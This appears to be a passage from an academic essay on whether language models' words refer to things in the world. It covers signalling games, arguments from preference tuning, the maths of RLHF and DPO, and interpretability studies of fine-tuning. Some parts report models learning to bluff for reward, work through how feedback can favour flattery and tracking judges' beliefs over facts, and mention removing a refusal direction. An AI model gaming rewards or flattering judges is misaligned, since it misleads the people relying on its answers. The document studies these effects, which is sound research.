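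A symbol of this kind may still be about something outside the networks, since the pictures do differ in the feature. But the sender's success with photographs of beavers is not evidence that its symbol means "beaver". Using any reliable difference between the pictures earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour the difference that people would mention. To infer what a signal refers to from its success, researchers have to rule out the other things it could track and still succeed.

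The different-picture game rules out some of them, because its symbols have to depend on something that two photographs of beavers share. This might still be something other than the beaver, such as the colour of the water behind it. The game was also much harder to learn. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded, compared with 96 for the same-picture game. Another approach is to add more candidates. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) notes that choosing among a few candidates is an easier version of describing an object fully. If the candidates include every possible object, the receiver has to reconstruct the target from the signal alone, so a single chance difference between two pictures would no longer be enough to identify it.

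These experiments also included some information about human categories, because the network that processed the photographs had learned from pictures that people had sorted into kinds. According to *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021), this is common in such research, which therefore shows how a code relates to the input it is given but not how communication might change what agents see. Bouchacourt and Baroni's networks still learned a code that made little use of the information about human categories in their input.

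### Codes between language models

Since then, researchers have begun to replace these small networks with language models. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), two copies of the model gpt-5.4-mini play Lewis's game. Both receive descriptions of several objects, and the sender must identify one using a signal that has no agreed meaning. The codes they develop depend on what information each agent retains from earlier rounds and in what form. In some experiments of this kind, the models' parameters stay fixed, and the agents improve because their instructions or stored notes change.

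In *GlossoGen* (2026), each agent has different information, so the agents have to communicate to succeed at a shared task. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models that process both images and text, using pictures of flags among other things. When the researchers explicitly asked them to, the models developed variants of language that may be more efficient for the task than ordinary language.

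Agents that invent new signals may use them for meanings they already have. Suppose two language models come to use "zib" for red objects. They link "zib" to "red" because doing so succeeds in the game, but they had already learned "red" from human text. *From Signals to Structure* describes the agents' language as connecting arbitrary signals to an already structured space of meanings. By contrast, the agents in the Talking Heads experiment had to develop the category for "left" as well as the word.

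So "zib" may refer to red things only because "red" already does. If "red" does not refer to them, a game with written descriptions will not help, because the receiver can succeed by matching "zib" to the word "red" in a description. A game with pictures could help, since the right choice would depend on the colours in the image, but researchers would have to separate what the models learned in the game from what they had already learned from pictures with human captions.

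## Chatbots trained on human preferences: the argument that their words refer

In 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, Butlin argued that whether a system's words, such as "red" or "rash", can refer to anything outside language depends on what the system is for. On this account, a chatbot with a job in the world could have states about the things its job concerns, but a model whose only job was to continue texts could not.

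Butlin's example was a medical chatbot that a healthcare company might soon build. A user would describe some symptoms, and the chatbot would ask questions, work out a likely diagnosis and recommend what to do. It would probably do this best by building up a record of the patient during the conversation, noting perhaps that there is a red patch of skin on the calf and that the patient lives in the tropics. Whether the advice was good would tend to depend on whether the record was accurate. Butlin reasoned from the function of the whole system to the information it needs, and from there to what its parts represent. A chatbot that diagnoses rashes needs information about rashes, so it probably has internal states that represent rashes, even though it receives only text.

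The function of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was to continue a text in a likely way. To do this, it had to track which words tend to follow "rash" but, in Butlin's view, nothing about skin. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, which could be an objection to this view, but Butlin replied that likely sentences are often true. When GPT-3 answers that Richard I was king of England before John, it may represent only that sentences to that effect are common. This would also explain why such a model repeats common misconceptions.

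Butlin held that only the uses that shaped a system affect what its states represent, and that prediction alone had shaped GPT-3. A doctor could use GPT-3 to help with diagnoses, just as someone could drive in a nail with the heel of a shoe, but neither was shaped for that purpose. On this view, the doctor's use doesn't affect what GPT-3's states represent.

### Borrowing the meaning of "headache"

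A chatbot has never seen a rash or had a headache. To explain how its words could still refer to such things, Butlin appealed to social externalism, the view that what someone's concept refers to depends partly on how other people use the word for it. In an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a patient believes that the arthritis in their joints has spread to their thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the belief is false. But it is still about arthritis, because the patient uses the word as part of a shared language and would accept a doctor's correction.

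Butlin thought that a chatbot could defer to people in the same way. Suppose it has learned that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, and it applies the word to a marker-pen mark on a user's skin. The user corrects it, and it stops using "tattoo" for such marks. A chatbot can also use people's reports as a detector. If one of its internal states becomes active whenever users report headaches, that state will correlate with headaches, imperfectly, but people misidentify things too.

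Some philosophers think that nobody can have the concept of pain without having felt pain. But Butlin pointed out that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, certainly understood English. Even if only sighted people can have one concept of red, others may have a different concept that is enough to understand the word. The comparison with Keller is limited, because she could touch many of the things that people named for her, while the chatbot has no senses.

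Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that deference does not distinguish chatbots from other language models. A model can learn from experts' texts how they use a word, and its states can correlate with things those texts describe. This seems right, but Butlin excluded GPT-3 because it had a purely linguistic function, not on grounds of deference. Deference only explains how a system that already has some other function could share our concepts.

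Butlin's chatbot was imaginary, and its designers would have given it its function. Grindrod (2024) notes in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that Butlin has since modified the position. The chatbots that companies later released are language models like GPT-3 with further training, so on Butlin's original reasoning their words can refer only if that training gave them a function outside language.

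### How preference tuning works

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. For simplicity, suppose it can give only two responses, "Canberra" with a probability of 40% and "Sydney" with a probability of 60%. In preference tuning, the model produces both responses and a judge chooses the better one, "Canberra". Developers collect many such choices on many subjects.

In RLHF, these choices train the model that supplies the rewards, called the reward model, which gives each response a score, *r*. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into the probability that a judge will prefer response A to response B:

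P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. As in pre-training, the penalty is a negative logarithm, here of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's actual choice:

loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

If the reward model scores "Canberra" at 1 and "Sydney" at 0, its loss is 0.31 when the judge chooses "Canberra" and 1.31 when the judge chooses "Sydney". Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss over all the comparisons.

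The language model then learns by reinforcement, earning the reward model's scores for its responses to new prompts. But the reward model learned from a limited range of responses, so its scores become unreliable if the language model starts to write very differently. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The quantity to maximise, on average, is

r(y) − β ln[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

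where π(y) is the probability that the model now gives to response y, π₀(y) is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5, the best probability for "Canberra" is about 83%. At that point the penalty has reduced the reward for "Canberra" from 1 to 0.63. The reward for "Sydney" has risen from 0 to 0.63, because the model now gives that response less often than it used to. The two are equal, so the model gains nothing by moving further in either direction. If β were 0.1, the best probability would be above 99.9%.

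Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, dispenses with the separate reward model. At the best point, each response's probability is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Rearranging this gives the difference between two scores in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

loss = −ln σ( β ln[ π(w) / π₀(w) ] − β ln[ π(l) / π₀(l) ] )

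where *w* is the response that the judge preferred and *l* is the other one. The language model can then learn directly from the judges' choices.

Before the first update, π and π₀ are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln σ(0), or 0.69. The model calculates its probabilities from a number for each response, called a logit, and the probability of "Canberra" is σ of the difference between the two logits. Each update raises the logit for "Canberra" and lowers the one for "Sydney" by the same amount. With β at 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, this amount is 0.5 times the probability the formula still gives to the wrong choice, which for the first update is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

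| Stage | Change to each logit | Probability of "Canberra" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | – | 40% | 0.69 |
| After one update | 0.25 | 52% | 0.58 |
| After two updates | 0.22 | 63% | 0.49 |

If every judge chooses "Canberra", updates will keep pushing its probability towards 100%. If 73% do, the probability will settle at 83%, as it did with the reward model. A real model's response has many tokens, and each update changes a huge number of parameters, but the loss is the same.

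No term in these formulas stands for Australia. Apart from the judge's choice, they contain only probabilities that the model assigns to text. If preference tuning gives the model a function outside language, it must do so through the standard the judges apply.

### The argument from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière first posted their argument in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and published it in the journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026. The 2023 version relied on RLHF and on the examples that users put in prompts. In the later version, they base their post-training argument on preference tuning more generally, and they also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training is sometimes enough. In their 2026 summary, fine-tuning is still the most straightforward case.

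They consider judges who rank responses only for factual accuracy, ignoring style and politeness. The argument then has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An internal state represents a thing if it carries information about the thing and learning selected it because it carries that information.
2. Some of a language model's states carry information, through its training text, about things outside language.
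3. When judges rank responses only for accuracy, a response's success depends on how things are outside language.
4. Tuning on these rankings selects some of the model's states because the information they carry helps it to respond accurately.
5. Therefore, some of the model's states represent things outside language.

Those states help produce the model's responses, so the conclusion extends to its words. If a state about Canberra leads the model to write "Canberra", the word is about Canberra too.

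The accuracy of a response depends on the world. If Australia moved its capital to Sydney tomorrow, "Canberra" would become the wrong response, even though the model's training data would not have changed. In pre-training, by contrast, the correct next token is whatever the text contains, even if the text is false. The move could affect the judges' rankings only after they learned of it, so a critic can say that they reward what they believe rather than what is true.

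Judges of real chatbots also reward qualities other than accuracy, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The argument is compatible with this, because a process can select for accuracy along with other qualities, just as natural selection can favour both speed and good eyesight in a hawk. But it makes the argument harder to apply to a particular state. If a judge approves of a chatbot's answer that is both true and pleasant to read, we can't tell from the approval alone which quality the judge rewarded.

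*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) describes training that comes closer to the example, although no people judged the responses. The method estimates how truthful the claims in each response are, treats the response with the higher average as the preferred one, and then trains the model with an algorithm such as DPO. Some estimates measure how well the claims agree with reference texts, and others use the model's own probabilities, on the assumption that the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

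Both methods aim at accuracy, but only the reference texts provide a standard of success outside the model. They give the argument some support, because the people who wrote them presumably tried to describe the world correctly. The model's own confidence gives the argument much less support. If the model were confident that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would make it more likely to say so, and nothing in the training would count this as a failure.

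The claim about selection is the hardest to establish. A single comparison about Australia could just make the word "Canberra" more likely after a certain question. Over thousands of comparisons on different subjects, the model would do better with a state that separates true claims from false ones. But that state would be about truth, or perhaps about how reliable a claim sounds, not about any particular city. For the word "Canberra" to refer to Canberra, training must also favour states that carry information about Canberra. It is reasonable to expect this, since a model can't reliably give accurate answers about a city without information about it. Whether preference tuning acts on such states depends on what changes inside the model.

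### Whether so small a step could make the difference

Grindrod thinks it would be odd if fine-tuning, "a relatively marginal procedure", determined whether a language model's states are about anything. Language models were already impressive without it. Before anyone fine-tuned GPT-3, it had outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks, and people who used it as a chatbot could see how capable it was.

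Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this objection confuses the question of how a model's states could be about the world with the question of why models write so well. Preference tuning is meant to answer only the first. Whether a state is about something doesn't depend on how impressive the system is. Many simple organisms have states that represent things, while a complex system might produce impressive outputs without having any such states. A training stage that adds little to a model's abilities can still change what counts as an error.

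Grindrod anticipated part of this reply, and does not claim that a system must perform well before its states can be about anything. Grindrod argues that language models' strong performance is the only reason we ask whether their states are meaningful, so it would be strange if the answer depended on something else. But the reason for asking a question may have nothing to do with its answer. A painting's beauty may make people wonder whether it is by Vermeer, but the answer depends on who painted it.

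Grindrod's worry has more force if it concerns what representation is meant to explain. On Shea's theory, we attribute representations to a system to explain how it succeeds. If GPT-3 could already name the capital of Australia, and the same state plays the same role after tuning, it seems arbitrary to mention Canberra only when explaining the later success. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that these are successes at different tasks. Before tuning, "Sydney" was the right prediction wherever it was the next word in the text. After tuning, "Sydney" is the wrong answer, and we need to mention that Canberra is the capital to explain why.

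A related difficulty comes from *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), which models post-training as learning to send each query to a suitable circuit formed in pre-training. For example, a model may have one circuit that solves mathematical problems slowly, with much backtracking, and another that aims for a clean, direct solution, and post-training teaches it which one to use. If this is right, the judges' rewards may select only which circuit handles each query, and not the states inside the circuits that carry information about the world.

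One reply compares the circuit to feathers, which probably first spread because they kept animals warm and were only later used for flight. Selection for flight helps explain why birds still have the feathers they do, so flight is now one of the functions of feathers. Similarly, a circuit that first developed to predict text could acquire the function of producing accurate answers, but only if later training helps explain why the circuit is still there. If that training only changes how often the model uses the circuit, and the circuit would have remained anyway, the comparison fails.

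The word "marginal" also fits current models less well than it did GPT-3. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what language models can do. Their reply would work even if fine-tuning added almost nothing, but this change removes some of the oddness that Grindrod pointed out.

One of Grindrod's own examples helps show what preference tuning could add. It involves a sophisticated artificial language whose words stand for nothing. A model trained on texts in this language could still learn to predict the next word and write convincing new texts, but nobody could rank those texts for factual accuracy, because they wouldn't describe anything. Ranking texts for accuracy therefore requires a connection between words and things, while predicting the next word does not.

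Grindrod does not conclude that chatbots' words are meaningless, and thinks we should apply theories of how words get their meaning rather than theories of how mental states do. In one theory of word meaning, from the philosopher Gareth Evans, some users of a name are producers, who know the thing it names, and others are consumers, who pick the name up from producers. Most people who use the name "Aristotle" are consumers. A language model could be a consumer too, so its word "Canberra" could refer to the city with or without preference tuning.

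This is a simpler argument that a chatbot's words refer, but the reference comes from the people whose language the model uses. The argument doesn't show that anything inside the model is about Canberra. Someone who worries that the model's words have only borrowed meanings, as SHRDLU's might, could accept everything Grindrod says about them and still have that worry.

### Two identical models

Søgaard's main objection starts with a language model, A, that is already so good at dialogue that fine-tuning has nothing to change. Fine-tuning A therefore produces a chatbot, B, with exactly the same parameters. If only chatbots' words refer, then B's words refer and A's don't. Now suppose that someone uploads both models to a website, and other people copy them and then copy the copies. On this view, all the models are identical, but only those that descend from B use words that refer to anything,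 which Søgaard finds absurd.

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a similar case, in which one model goes through pre-training and preference tuning, and another goes through only pre-training but ends up with the same parameters by an extraordinary coincidence. The two models would behave identically, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that some of their states can differ in what they represent. The second model's states represent only what pre-training selected them to represent, while some of the first model's states represent more. This result is milder than the one Søgaard describes, because the second model may still have some states that are about the world.

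They need not say the same about Søgaard's A and B. In their argument, training gives a state its content only if training selected that state. Fine-tuning changed nothing in B, so it doesn't explain why B has its states. Pre-training explains them, as it does in A, so the two models have the same content.

One might object that selection can preserve things as well as change them. A rat's habit of pressing a lever will fade if the rewards stop, so continued rewards explain why the rat still has the habit. A model's parameters, by contrast, stay exactly as they are without further training, so rewards that didn't change them didn't preserve them either. But in ordinary fine-tuning, updates on one subject can damage a state that is useful for another, and later updates can repair the damage, so a state may survive partly because it helps the model to answer accurately.

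The mathematics also limits how often Søgaard's case could arise. In RLHF, if every response the model gives earns the same score, training does not favor any of them, and a model that had not yet moved from its starting point would stay unchanged. In DPO, the size of the first update depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, not on how good its answers already are. If the model in the worked example had begun by giving "Canberra" a probability of 99%, the first update would still have changed each logit by 0.25 and raised the probability to 99.4%. Updates from different comparisons could cancel out, but only by coincidence.

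Søgaard has a second version that avoids this reply. If fine-tuning changed only one parameter out of a billion, at the hundredth decimal place, it would be absurd for that change to make the model's words refer when they didn't before. But the argument from post-training doesn't imply that any change is enough. A change that small wouldn't affect the model's answers, so it could hardly explain why any of the model's states are there. As training continues, it explains the presence of more of these states. There may be no exact point at which a state acquires a new function, but the same is true in biology, where nobody can name the generation in which feathers became organs of flight.

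In another of Søgaard's examples, one company tunes a copy of a model to be non-sexist, another tunes a second copy to be socialist, and the two copies turn out identical. Søgaard asks whether the same output would mean different things in the two copies. It need not, because both kinds of training could have selected the same state for carrying information about wages, even though the companies applied different standards. In that case, "wages" would refer to wages in both copies.

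The remaining case is coincidence, in which two identical models really do have different histories of selection. It is not absurd in itself for identical things to differ because of their histories. A perfect copy of a Vermeer is not a Vermeer, even though nobody could tell the two apart from the canvas. But representations are meant to explain behaviour, whereas calling a painting a Vermeer is not meant to explain how it looks. If the two models always produce the same outputs, the difference in what their states represent can't help us predict what either model will do. It can only help explain how each model came to have those states.

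Whether this consequence is acceptable depends on what one wants from a theory of representation. Success semantics avoids it because it takes no account of history. But under that theory it is hard to specify which successes count for a system without desires. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the model's history to specify them, because the standard that shaped a state determines what would count as an error.

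## What fine-tuning changes inside a language model

The argument from post-training claims that preference tuning gives a model's states new functions. If so, tuning should help explain why the model has those states, since it might create them, alter them or keep them in place. Researchers can look for these effects by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, but they first need a way to identify a state and determine what it does.

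### Finding a state and testing it

Othello-GPT, the model trained on transcripts of a board game, illustrates the usual method. Researchers record the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as it reads each move. They know what the board looked like at that point, so they can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict what is on a given square from those numbers. In Othello-GPT, the information about the squares lies along directions, which are fixed patterns in which some numbers rise while others fall.

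A successful probe shows that a state carries information, but not that the model uses it. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to alter the state, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

A language model can represent information without using it well. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed names of fruit on a hidden grid, gave language models a list of the fruits passed on a random walk across it, and asked them to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Probes could recover which fruits were neighbours, but the models often answered wrongly. When the prompt also contained solved examples from other grids, the models did much better, although the probes did no better than before. Erasing the information about the grid also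 harmed the answers more when the prompt contained examples, so the models had built a map in both cases but relied on it more with examples.

### The argument from pre-training

Nobody rewarded Othello-GPT for representing the board, so Coelho Mollo and Millière use it to argue that pre-training alone can sometimes give a model's internal states world-involving functions. Tracking the board would help the model reduce its penalty for poor predictions. At the start of a game, 60 squares are empty but only four moves are legal. If players choose among legal moves at random, a model that assigns equal probability to every empty square has an average penalty of ln 60, or about 4.1. A model that assigns equal probability to only the legal moves reduces this to ln 4, or about 1.4. It could memorise the first few moves, but later in the game there are too many possible sequences to memorise. Many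 of them lead to the same board, so tracking the board is more efficient.

Lowering the prediction penalty is mathematically equivalent to finding a shorter encoding of the text, and the shortest encoding of a text about a structured world often uses that structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore count Othello-GPT's states as wrong if they do not match the board.

The example is less helpful for words like "Canberra", because the transcript of an Othello game determines the board. If someone playing with real pieces wrote down a wrong but legal move, the model would track the board that the transcript implies, not the one on the table. A sceptic can therefore say that the model's states are about a complicated pattern in the text. No rule for reading a text determines which city is the capital of Australia, so a model has to learn this from what people have written, and some of them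 are wrong. The argument from pre-training is strongest where the text follows strict rules, but that is also where it is hardest to distinguish tracking the world from tracking the text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can set a task in which success depends on the world. For example, it might pair colour words with the numbers a screen uses to display those colours, and ask for the numbers for "cyan". They argue that the model may then select suitable patterns of activity as it works out its answer. But the model gets no feedback on whether its answer was right, so this is a weaker form of selection than training.

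### Facts, truth and refusal before and after

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared pre-trained models with fine-tuned versions of the same models, mainly from the Llama and Mistral families. To find where a model stores a fact, they used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France":

1. The model judges the true statement while the researchers record its activity at every layer and every word.
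2. It judges the false statement.
3. It judges the false statement again, but this time the researchers replace its activity at one layer and one word with the activity from the true statement.

If the model's answer moves from "false" towards "true", the activity at that place carries information that the answer depends on. Repeating the third step for each place produces a map of where the knowledge is. For the Llama models, the maps from before and after fine-tuning correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.

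Du and colleagues also transplanted activity between the pre-trained and fine-tuned models. Transplants from the pre-trained model into the fine-tuned one almost always worked, but transplants in the other direction often failed. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning keeps the old representations of facts and develops new ones.

They found a direction for truth by subtracting the model's average activity for false statements from its average for true ones. Fine-tuning hardly changed this direction. A probe trained on the pre-trained Llama model could classify the fine-tuned models' states as true or false about as accurately as probes trained on those models, differing by less than four percentage points on each set of statements. Adding or subtracting the pre-trained model's direction also switched the fine-tuned models' answers about as well as using their own directions did.

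The direction for refusing harmful requests did change. When the researchers removed the fine-tuned Llama model's own refusal direction, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 1%. Removing the pre-trained model's direction instead reduced them only to 95%.

These results make it unlikely that fine-tuning created the truth direction or the places where the models store familiar facts. Fine-tuning more plausibly selected the new representations of facts. But Du and colleagues found similar patterns in models that had learned only from examples of good responses, so the comparison cannot show that judges' preferences were responsible. Fine-tuning could also increase a direction's influence on what the model writes without changing the direction itself, as examples in the prompt did for the maps of fruit.

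### How many parameters change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared models' parameters before and after fine-tuning. Training on example responses changed most of the parameters, while reinforcement learning and preference tuning changed only about 5% to 30% of them. When they repeated two of these latter runs but updated only the parameters that had changed the first time, they ended up with almost the same models.

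This seems to support Grindrod's description of fine-tuning as marginal, but part of the effect comes from rounding. Models usually compute with a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that each step of reinforcement learning pushes about 99% of the parameters up or down, but about 99% keep the same rounded value. For example, a parameter of 0.01 has to change by roughly 0.00004 before its rounded value changes, and a typical step is less than a tenth of that. A more precise copy of the parameters keeps these small changes, which can add up. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of changed parameters grows as training continues. Using a count designed for this number format, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that between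 36% and 92% of parameters stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with at most about 19% after training on examples.

We can't infer how many states changed from the number of parameters that changed. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes were spread across nearly all parts of the model, and a state usually depends on a great many parameters. A state could change considerably after changes to only a few of them, or stay much the same after changes to many.

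### New abilities or likelier ones

A model may also improve because it uses an existing ability more often. To separate this from learning something new, researchers let the model try each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving the problem in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose a test has two problems, and reinforcement learning makes the model good at one but unable to solve the other:

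| | Problem A, each attempt | Problem B, each attempt | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in open models trained with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check of the answer. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts before the training than after it. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because 24 of 25 of the hardest problems that the original model solved on another test had at least one solution with correct reasoning.

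Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can add abilities. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three larger models kept a clear lead over their original versions as the number of attempts grew, but it tested only up to 16 attempts, which may be too few for the original models to catch up. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains even with 256 attempts. Its method gives the model guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the model's limits, then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. The new abilities may therefore have come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might add abilities with longer training or more interaction with an environment.

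If Yue and colleagues are right about the models they tested, the states behind the correct solutions mostly existed before the reward training. The rewards would then explain how often the model uses those states, but not where they came from.

### When random rewards work

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the content of the reward matters by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, with five kinds of reward. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in a standard test.

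| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |
| Nothing: each response had a 50% chance of reward | 21.4 |

The random rewards did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, yet they produced a gain nearly three quarters as large as the gain from correct rewards. The result of rewarding wrong answers is a little less strange, because a response with a wrong answer may still contain mostly good reasoning.

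Much of the improvement came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing code more often. Before training with random rewards, 65% of its responses included a short computer program as part of the reasoning. The model could not run these programs, but its answers were right much more often when it wrote one. Random rewards raised the share of responses with code to over 90%. Shao and colleagues also got a 15-point gain without any training by making each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

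The training method makes a response more likely if it scores above the average for the same question, so random rewards shouldn't favour any response over another. But the method also limits how much each round can change the model. Shao and colleagues calculate that this limit slightly favours whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed the limit, some runs improved and others got worse.

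*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the explanation unsettled. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could complete more than half of the problems, while a Llama model could complete fewer than 4%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether the limit explains the gains. On this view, a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

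Memorised problems can't fully explain why training with random rewards sometimes improves a model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of training on newly generated arithmetic problems, using versions of the OLMo-2 model saved at different points in its early training. One version solved 13.5% of the problems at first. After training with random rewards, four of its eight copies solved between 59% and 77.5%, and the average gain across all eight was 26.8 percentage points. Random rewards had little effect on versions saved at other points, or made them worse.

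### What random rewards rule out

Random rewards serve as a control for the argument from feedback. If a state becomes more influential when rewards are random, its connection with the right answer can't be why the rewards strengthened it, because the rewards would have been the same if the right answers had been different. Mao and colleagues prove that, for random rewards in general, changing which answers count as correct doesn't change how training is likely to go. So a higher score after fine-tuning is not enough to show that training selected a state for tracking the right answer.

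Correct rewards can have effects that random rewards don't. Under correct rewards, Qwen's use of code rose at first but then fell as its reasoning in ordinary language improved, which did not happen with random rewards. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage on a competition written after the model's training data ended. An OLMo-2 version that initially solved 2.5% of the arithmetic problems gained an average of 79.5 points with correct rewards and only 4.3 with random rewards, so the information in the reward explains most of the improvement in that case.

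Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, made a closer comparison. Their model had to say whether a conclusion followed from certain facts and rules. It could always earn a fixed reward by saying "yes", even when it was bluffing. To earn the reward for "no", it had to list everything that did follow, and a program checked the list. In a second version, a lottery decided whether "no" earned the reward, with the odds set to the model's chance of success at the start. When bluffing earned slightly more reward at first, all four models under the lottery ended up bluffing almost all the time. The four models under the checker also began to bluff more, but then recovered and answered honestly in 68% to 85% of the cases where "no" was right. They could recover because better lists earned more reward, so being right helps explain what they learned.

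### Whether keeping a state counts as selection

Defenders of the argument from post-training can reply that a state doesn't have to change to gain a function. Fine-tuning might select the truth direction by keeping it in place, just as continued rewards maintain a rat's habit of pressing a lever.

This reply works only if the state would have weakened or disappeared without rewards that depended on accuracy. Some evidence suggests that abilities need this kind of protection. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that random rewards eventually made a Llama model worse at mathematics, and at one point in OLMo-2's training they lowered its average score by 11.8 points. Updates that carry no information about the right answer can evidently do damage, and correct rewards might prevent or repair it. Mukherjee and colleagues found a possible sign of such repair in one training run, where the updates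 to about 8% of the parameters cancelled out. But updates can also cancel out by chance, and 72% of the parameters never changed.

However, a fall in a model's score doesn't show that its internal states have decayed. When Bottman and Oblomkov's models stopped answering honestly and bluffed instead, a probe trained before the reinforcement learning could still detect the truth from their internal activity. In that case, the state lasted without a reward for honesty, at least for the length of the experiment.

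A direct test would be to train some copies of a model with correct rewards and others with random rewards, checking the same internal state at intervals during training with both a probe and an intervention. If the state faded only under random rewards, the correct rewards would help explain why it persisted in the other copies. If it persisted equally well under both, its persistence would be no reason to think it had gained a new function.

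The importance of the result depends on what pre-training has already done. If pre-training gave a state the function of tracking Canberra, maintenance would only add a second explanation for the same content. If pre-training gave the state no function outside language and fine-tuning left it unchanged, maintenance would have to supply its whole connection to the city.

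## Whether feedback ties words to the world or to human approval

Even if fine-tuning gives a model's states new functions, those functions may concern people's opinions rather than the things those opinions are about. A judge who rewards "Canberra" over "Sydney" as the name of Australia's capital would reward "Sydney" if they believed it was the capital. Critics of the argument from post-training therefore suspect that preference tuning selects states for matching what judges believe or like.

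*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who provide training text and feedback, and that people can easily distort those truths. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model represents a class of appropriate writing constructed by its makers. On this view, a chatbot that answers "Canberra" has produced the kind of sentence its developers wanted, and whether the sentence is accurate is a separate question.

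Even if a symbol means whatever some process optimised it to reflect, as teleosemantics holds, that doesn't settle the dispute by itself. After RLHF, the chatbot's word "Canberra" could have been optimised to reflect the reward model's score, the judges' choices that the score predicts, or the city the judges had in mind, depending on how far back we trace the training signal.

### What each kind of state would earn

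Suppose judges ask a model 100 yes-or-no questions and are all wrong about the same 20. They approve of exactly the answers they believe, and the model earns a point for each approval. A model that relies on a state tracking the facts earns 80 points, while one that relies on a state tracking the judges' beliefs earns 100.

Judges may also like an answer they don't believe. Suppose 10 of the 80 questions they are right about concern their own prospects, such as whether a judge's business plan will probably succeed. The judges know the honest answer is no, but they give the point for "yes".

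| What the model's state tracks | Points if judges approve what they believe | Points if they prefer flattery on 10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | 80 | 70 |
| The judges' beliefs | 100 | 90 |
| The judges' approval | 100 | 100 |

Tracking the facts earns most of the points in both cases, but that is not enough for training to select a state that does so. On the 80 questions that the judges are right about, the facts and the judges' beliefs lead to the same answer, so those questions cannot favour one state over the other. The other 20 all favour tracking the beliefs.

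This result depends on the judges making the same mistakes. Suppose instead that each judge is wrong about a different random set of 20 questions, and that the model can't tell who is judging. If we leave flattery aside, judges approve the true answer to any question 80% of the time and the false answer 20% of the time. A model that tracks the facts earns 80 points on average, and no other strategy can do better, because the model can't predict which judge will make which mistake. Feedback therefore teaches a model human errors only if the model can predict them. Common misconceptions are predictable, since people also write them down, but lapses of attention mostly aren't.

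### Co-occurrence, belief and understanding

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the objection on teleosemantic grounds, arguing that current language models have serious difficulty meeting the theory's condition on selection history. It concludes that the internal states of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics (patterns in which words appear together), and that fine-tuning then redirects those states towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their annotations of a model's outputs.

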